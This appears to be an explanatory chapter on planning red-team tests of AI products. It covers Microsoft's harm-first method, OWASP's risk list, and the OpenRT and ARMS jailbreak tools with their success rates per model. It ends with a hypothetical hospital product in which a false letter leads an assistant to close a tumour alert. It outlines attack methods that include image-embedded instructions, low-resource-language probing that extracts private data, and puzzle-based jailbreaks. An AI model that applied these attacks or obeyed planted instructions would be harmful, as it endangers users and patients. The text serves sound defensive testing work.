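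## Planning a red-team test for each kind of system

A red team with a few weeks to test a product can't try every attack described so far, and many wouldn't apply to it. To choose which attacks to try, testers need to know what enters the system, who controls each input, what the output can trigger, which harms matter and which attackers are realistic.

The test depends on what an attacker controls and what the system can do. A malware author controls every byte of a file, and the detector can only block the file or let it run, so the tester needs altered malware that still works. Strangers write much of what an email assistant reads, and the assistant may be able to send messages, so the tester needs to plant instructions in incoming emails and check what the assistant does as well as what it writes. Once testers know these things about a system, they can look up the matching attacks in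 NIST's taxonomy.

### Starting from the harm

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team plans its work. When the team was set up in 2018, it tested mainly for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on classifiers. By October 2024, it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 generative products. Images and audio had given attackers more ways in, and agents with access to tools had increased the damage an attack could do.

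The team breaks each attack down into the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The testers start with the impact and work backwards. Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that summarises email, and the harm it fears is a user clicking a malicious link. The assistant would have to put the link in a summary. To make that happen, an attacker needs the assistant to obey text inside an email, and anyone can send an email. The realistic attacker is therefore a scammer with an email account, and the testers don't need access to the model's weights.

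The actor may also mean no harm. Microsoft's testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. They also asked an image generator for office scenes without specifying anyone's gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. Accidental failures matter for narrow systems too, since a road-sign recogniser will process far more signs with snow or faded paint than signs with adversarial stickers.

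Testers can shorten the list of attacks by considering what the model can do. A small model that can't read Base64 won't follow instructions written in it, so testing that attack would waste time. The application determines how much a failure matters. The same language model might help someone write stories or summarise patient records, and a false statement does much more damage in a patient summary than in a story.

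### How far simple attacks go

Microsoft's team found that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One vision-language model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers wrote the request on an image. In another operation, the testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions, then planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data.

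Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same products, so their finding is an experienced team's judgement, not a measurement. They support it with the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which NIST's taxonomy also uses. Together these are good evidence of what attackers usually do, but weaker evidence of what the best attack could achieve. The advice also suits chatbots better than some narrow systems. Years of ordinary play didn't reveal KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack, so a test plan for a narrow system that attackers can download should leave time to search for such weaknesses.

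Some weaknesses are outside the model. One video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to contact internal systems outsiders can't reach. A tester who checked only what the model wrote about each video would have missed this.

### OWASP's list of risks

Testers can use a published list of risks to catch something they have overlooked. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, released a new edition of its list for language-model applications on 3 August and credits it to hundreds of security experts (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or independence than its job requires.

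OWASP's prompt-injection entry now covers cross-modal attacks, in which the instructions are in an image, an audio track or a video. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, it also covers instructions that people can't see or read, and instructions that persist in an assistant's memory. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM App*, dev-angelist's online notes on the 2025 edition, already lists instructions embedded in an image as an example. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP as placing the risk "everywhere a model reads untrusted input". A tester who plants instructions in a web page should therefore also try them in every other format the product accepts.

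Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. This time, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one year of imperfect data can't outweigh the experts' votes.

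The vote and the incident data differed most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried it, or if victims never noticed the hidden instructions. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and ended up seventh.

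The weighting alone doesn't explain the order. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked about the same in the vote and the incidents, would have scored about 2 and come first. OWASP presumably combined scores in which prompt injection had a large lead among voters. A tester can't infer from a category's rank how likely that attack is to work on a particular product.

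Respan recommends naming the feature that makes each category possible, such as the memory in which an injection could persist. Testing some categories, including data poisoning, also requires access to the developer's build process. Testers without that access should report the category as untested, not passed. They should also record which edition of the list they used, because the label LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, in which attackers run up costs or overload a service. The list covers only language-model applications, so a hospital that used nothing else would leave out evasion attacks on a tumour classifier.

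### What automated tools add

Automated tools can run far more attacks than people can. In January, Wang, Chen and colleagues released a program that includes 37 published attacks (*OpenRT*, 2026). Their results cover the 35 attacks that don't need the model's weights. On requests from HarmBench, these attacks succeeded an average of 49.14% of the time across 20 models. Averages for individual models ranged from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

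The table compares the two models with the lowest averages. Mousetrap hides a request inside nested logic puzzles, MML splits an encoded request between text and an image, and EvoSynth uses several AI agents to write and improve attack code.

| Attacks | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 35, average | 22.9% | 13.4% |
| 26 text attacks, average | 25.7% | 11.4% |
| 9 image attacks, average | 14.9% | 19.2% |
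| Mousetrap | 97.5% | 0% |
| MML | 4.5% | 75.0% |
| EvoSynth | 99.0% | 74.0% |

A tester who used only Mousetrap would have concluded that Claude Haiku 4.5 was secure and GPT-5.2 highly vulnerable. A tester who used only MML would have concluded the opposite. This is the best argument for testing with many attacks. It is also a reason to distrust the average success rate, because adding an old attack that no longer works lowers the average, while a real attacker would choose the most effective attack. Wang and colleagues also conclude that images often get past safeguards built for text. That fits the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on GPT-5.2 the image attacks had a lower average success rate than the text attacks.

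A low success rate can also mean that the tool isn't working properly. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 0.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a collection of attacks from 2023 succeeded on 92.5%. AutoDAN-Turbo was one of the strongest attacks in the speech experiments on omni-models, so its setup in OpenRT may be at fault. Before treating a low rate as a sign that a model is secure, a tester should run the attack on a model that the attack is known to break.

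OpenRT applies a fixed collection of methods. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes an agent that chooses and combines attacks as it goes. The agent has 17 attacks to draw on, of which 11 are new, including harmful requests disguised as flowcharts, email threads or news reports. Running on GPT-4o, it picks an attack, creates the text and image, sends them to the target and receives a score from a judge. If the score is too low, it revises the attack, for up to 30 turns.

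Such agents tend to find one trick and repeat it. ARMS therefore keeps a memory with one slot for each pairing of a risk and an attack, and stores the most harmful result in each slot. On the i-th request, it ignores this memory with probability

εᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−(i − 1)).

That is 100% on the first request, 43% on the second, 22% on the third and about 11% by the sixth. The agent therefore explores freely only at the start and later relies on the memory to keep its attacks varied.

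Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and four sizes of the open model InternVL3. On Claude Sonnet 4, the ARMS agent's reported success rates ranged from 73.8% to 96.0% across six sets of requests, compared with 22% at most for plain requests. Part of the advantage comes from repeated attempts. On one set, trying every attack on each request and keeping the best result scored 84.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while ARMS scored 95.2%. Chen and colleagues credit the difference to the agent's reasoning, but the agent also had up to 30 turns and could learn from the judge's scores.

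Both tools depend heavily on automated judges. OpenRT uses GPT-4o-mini and counts only the top score of 5 as a success. ARMS uses GPT-4o, and when Chen and colleagues switched to o3-mini, another OpenAI model, one success rate rose from 76.9% to 100%. On three of the six sets, the ARMS success rate is the average judge score, so ten half-harmful answers would count as 50% even if none fully complied. An agent that keeps revising until the judge records a success may also find answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Microsoft's team found language-model judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

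### A hospital product with three parts

Suppose a hospital buys a product with three AI components. A classifier examines CT scans and raises an alert when it finds a suspected tumour. A vision-language model reads scanned letters and reports from other clinics and summarises them. A text assistant answers staff questions using those summaries and can book appointments and close alerts. The table gives a hypothetical test plan.

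| | Tumour classifier | Report reader | Text assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Scans from outside clinics | Scanned letters and reports | Typed questions and the reader's summaries |
| Realistic attacker | Criminal with access to the transfer system and a copy of the model | Anyone who can send the hospital a document | Staff member misusing an account |
| Test method | Gradient attacks, plus scans from unfamiliar machines | Printed instructions and false statements, each paired with a clean copy | Jailbreaks written by clinicians, then automated variations |
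| Measure | Share of tumours still detected | Share of summaries that lose or reverse a finding only in the altered copy | Share of requests that lead to a dangerous answer or action within 50 tries |
| Stopping rule | Two new attacks in a row, built against the current version, cause no further misses | No failures in 299 letters covering every document type | No new kind of failure in 40 hours of expert work |

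The classifier's stopping rule requires new attacks because, after retraining, KataGo and several malware detectors resisted familiar attacks but failed against new ones. The scans from unfamiliar machines test for failures that can happen without an attacker.

If the reader made no mistakes on 299 letters, that would be fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, because a reader that failed on 1% of such letters would have just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of getting them all right. This applies only to letters like those in the test, and an attacker who studied the reader could write one that the testers had not thought of.

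The rule for when to stop testing the assistant is based on what an attack would cost the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is completely secure, and that defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They recommend alternating between attacks and repairs until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Forty hours would be reasonable if the likely attacker is a curious employee, but too little if the assistant could release thousands of patient records.

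Clinicians would also have to check the assistant's automated judge. Suppose the judge flags 10% of answers as dangerous. The clinicians review a sample and find that it catches 80% of dangerous answers (TPR) and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones (FPR). Solving the formula for judge error for the true rate of dangerous answers gives

(measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 6.7%.

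If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers, we would expect to measure the same 10% rate for an assistant that gave no dangerous answers.

### A failure between the parts

Now suppose all three components pass. A patient's scan arrives from an outside clinic, and the classifier correctly raises an alert. Someone has added a false sentence to the accompanying letter, saying that a hospital doctor has already reviewed the scan and ruled out a tumour. The report reader correctly includes this in its summary, because its job is to report what letters contain. The hospital lets the assistant close an alert once a doctor has reviewed the scan. The assistant closes this one based on the summary, and no doctor ever looks at the scan.

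The classifier found the tumour, the reader summarised the letter accurately, and the assistant followed the hospital's rule. The product still missed the tumour because the summary left out that the claim came from an outside letter, not the hospital's own records. Results from the separate tests couldn't have predicted this. If each part handled 99% of cases correctly and failures were independent, multiplying the rates would give 0.99³, or about 97%, for the whole product, but that estimate excludes failures that occur when every part works correctly.

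To find the fault, testers would send matched scans and letters through the whole product and count how many genuine alerts it closed before a doctor opened the scan. The developer could fix it by letting the assistant close an alert only when the hospital's own system shows that a doctor has viewed the scan. Training the reader to resist instructions would not help, because the letter contains none.

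### Testing the model or the product

Microsoft's team tests both models and complete products, but argues that attacking the model alone can mislead, because a weakness in the model may be unreachable in the finished product, and the product may have weaknesses that the model doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack that no improvement to the model's refusals would have prevented, in which Weiss and colleagues reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens as they were sent.

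OWASP's advice also favours product testing. In the passage quoted by Invicti, OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure nothing important breaks when someone does fool it, which only a test of the whole product can check.

The best reason to test models separately is that developers put the same model into many products. If 500 hospitals use the same report reader, its developer can find a weakness once and repair it for all of them, while 500 product tests might each miss it. A product's filters can also hide a weakness in the model until someone changes the filters. Buyers comparing models also need to send each one the same requests. Because ARMS adapts its attacks to each target, Chen and colleagues also selected 1,020 fixed test cases for such comparisons. However, these cases came from attacks that had worked on particular models,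 so they may be more likely to succeed against those models than against others.

Product tests have their own limits. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, pointed out to ReversingLabs that an agent may act differently each time it runs, so a developer can't inspect all of its behaviour in advance. A product test also goes out of date when the developer replaces any component.

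Testers can avoid some of this repetition by skipping the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output. A tester who makes this assumption can test the rest of the hospital product without a working jailbreak. The tester can write the worst summary that a deceived reader might produce, give it to the assistant, and see whether the alert stays open. If it stays open because the hospital's software blocks the assistant from closing it, that protection should still work after the model is changed.

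This shortcut works only where something outside the model can stop the harm. When the tumour classifier misses a tumour, it raises no alert, and nothing later in the product would correct the mistake unless a doctor examines every scan anyway. The hospital therefore has to test the classifier itself thoroughly, and again after each update. For the assistant's power to close alerts, the hospital's time is better spent on the permissions around the model.
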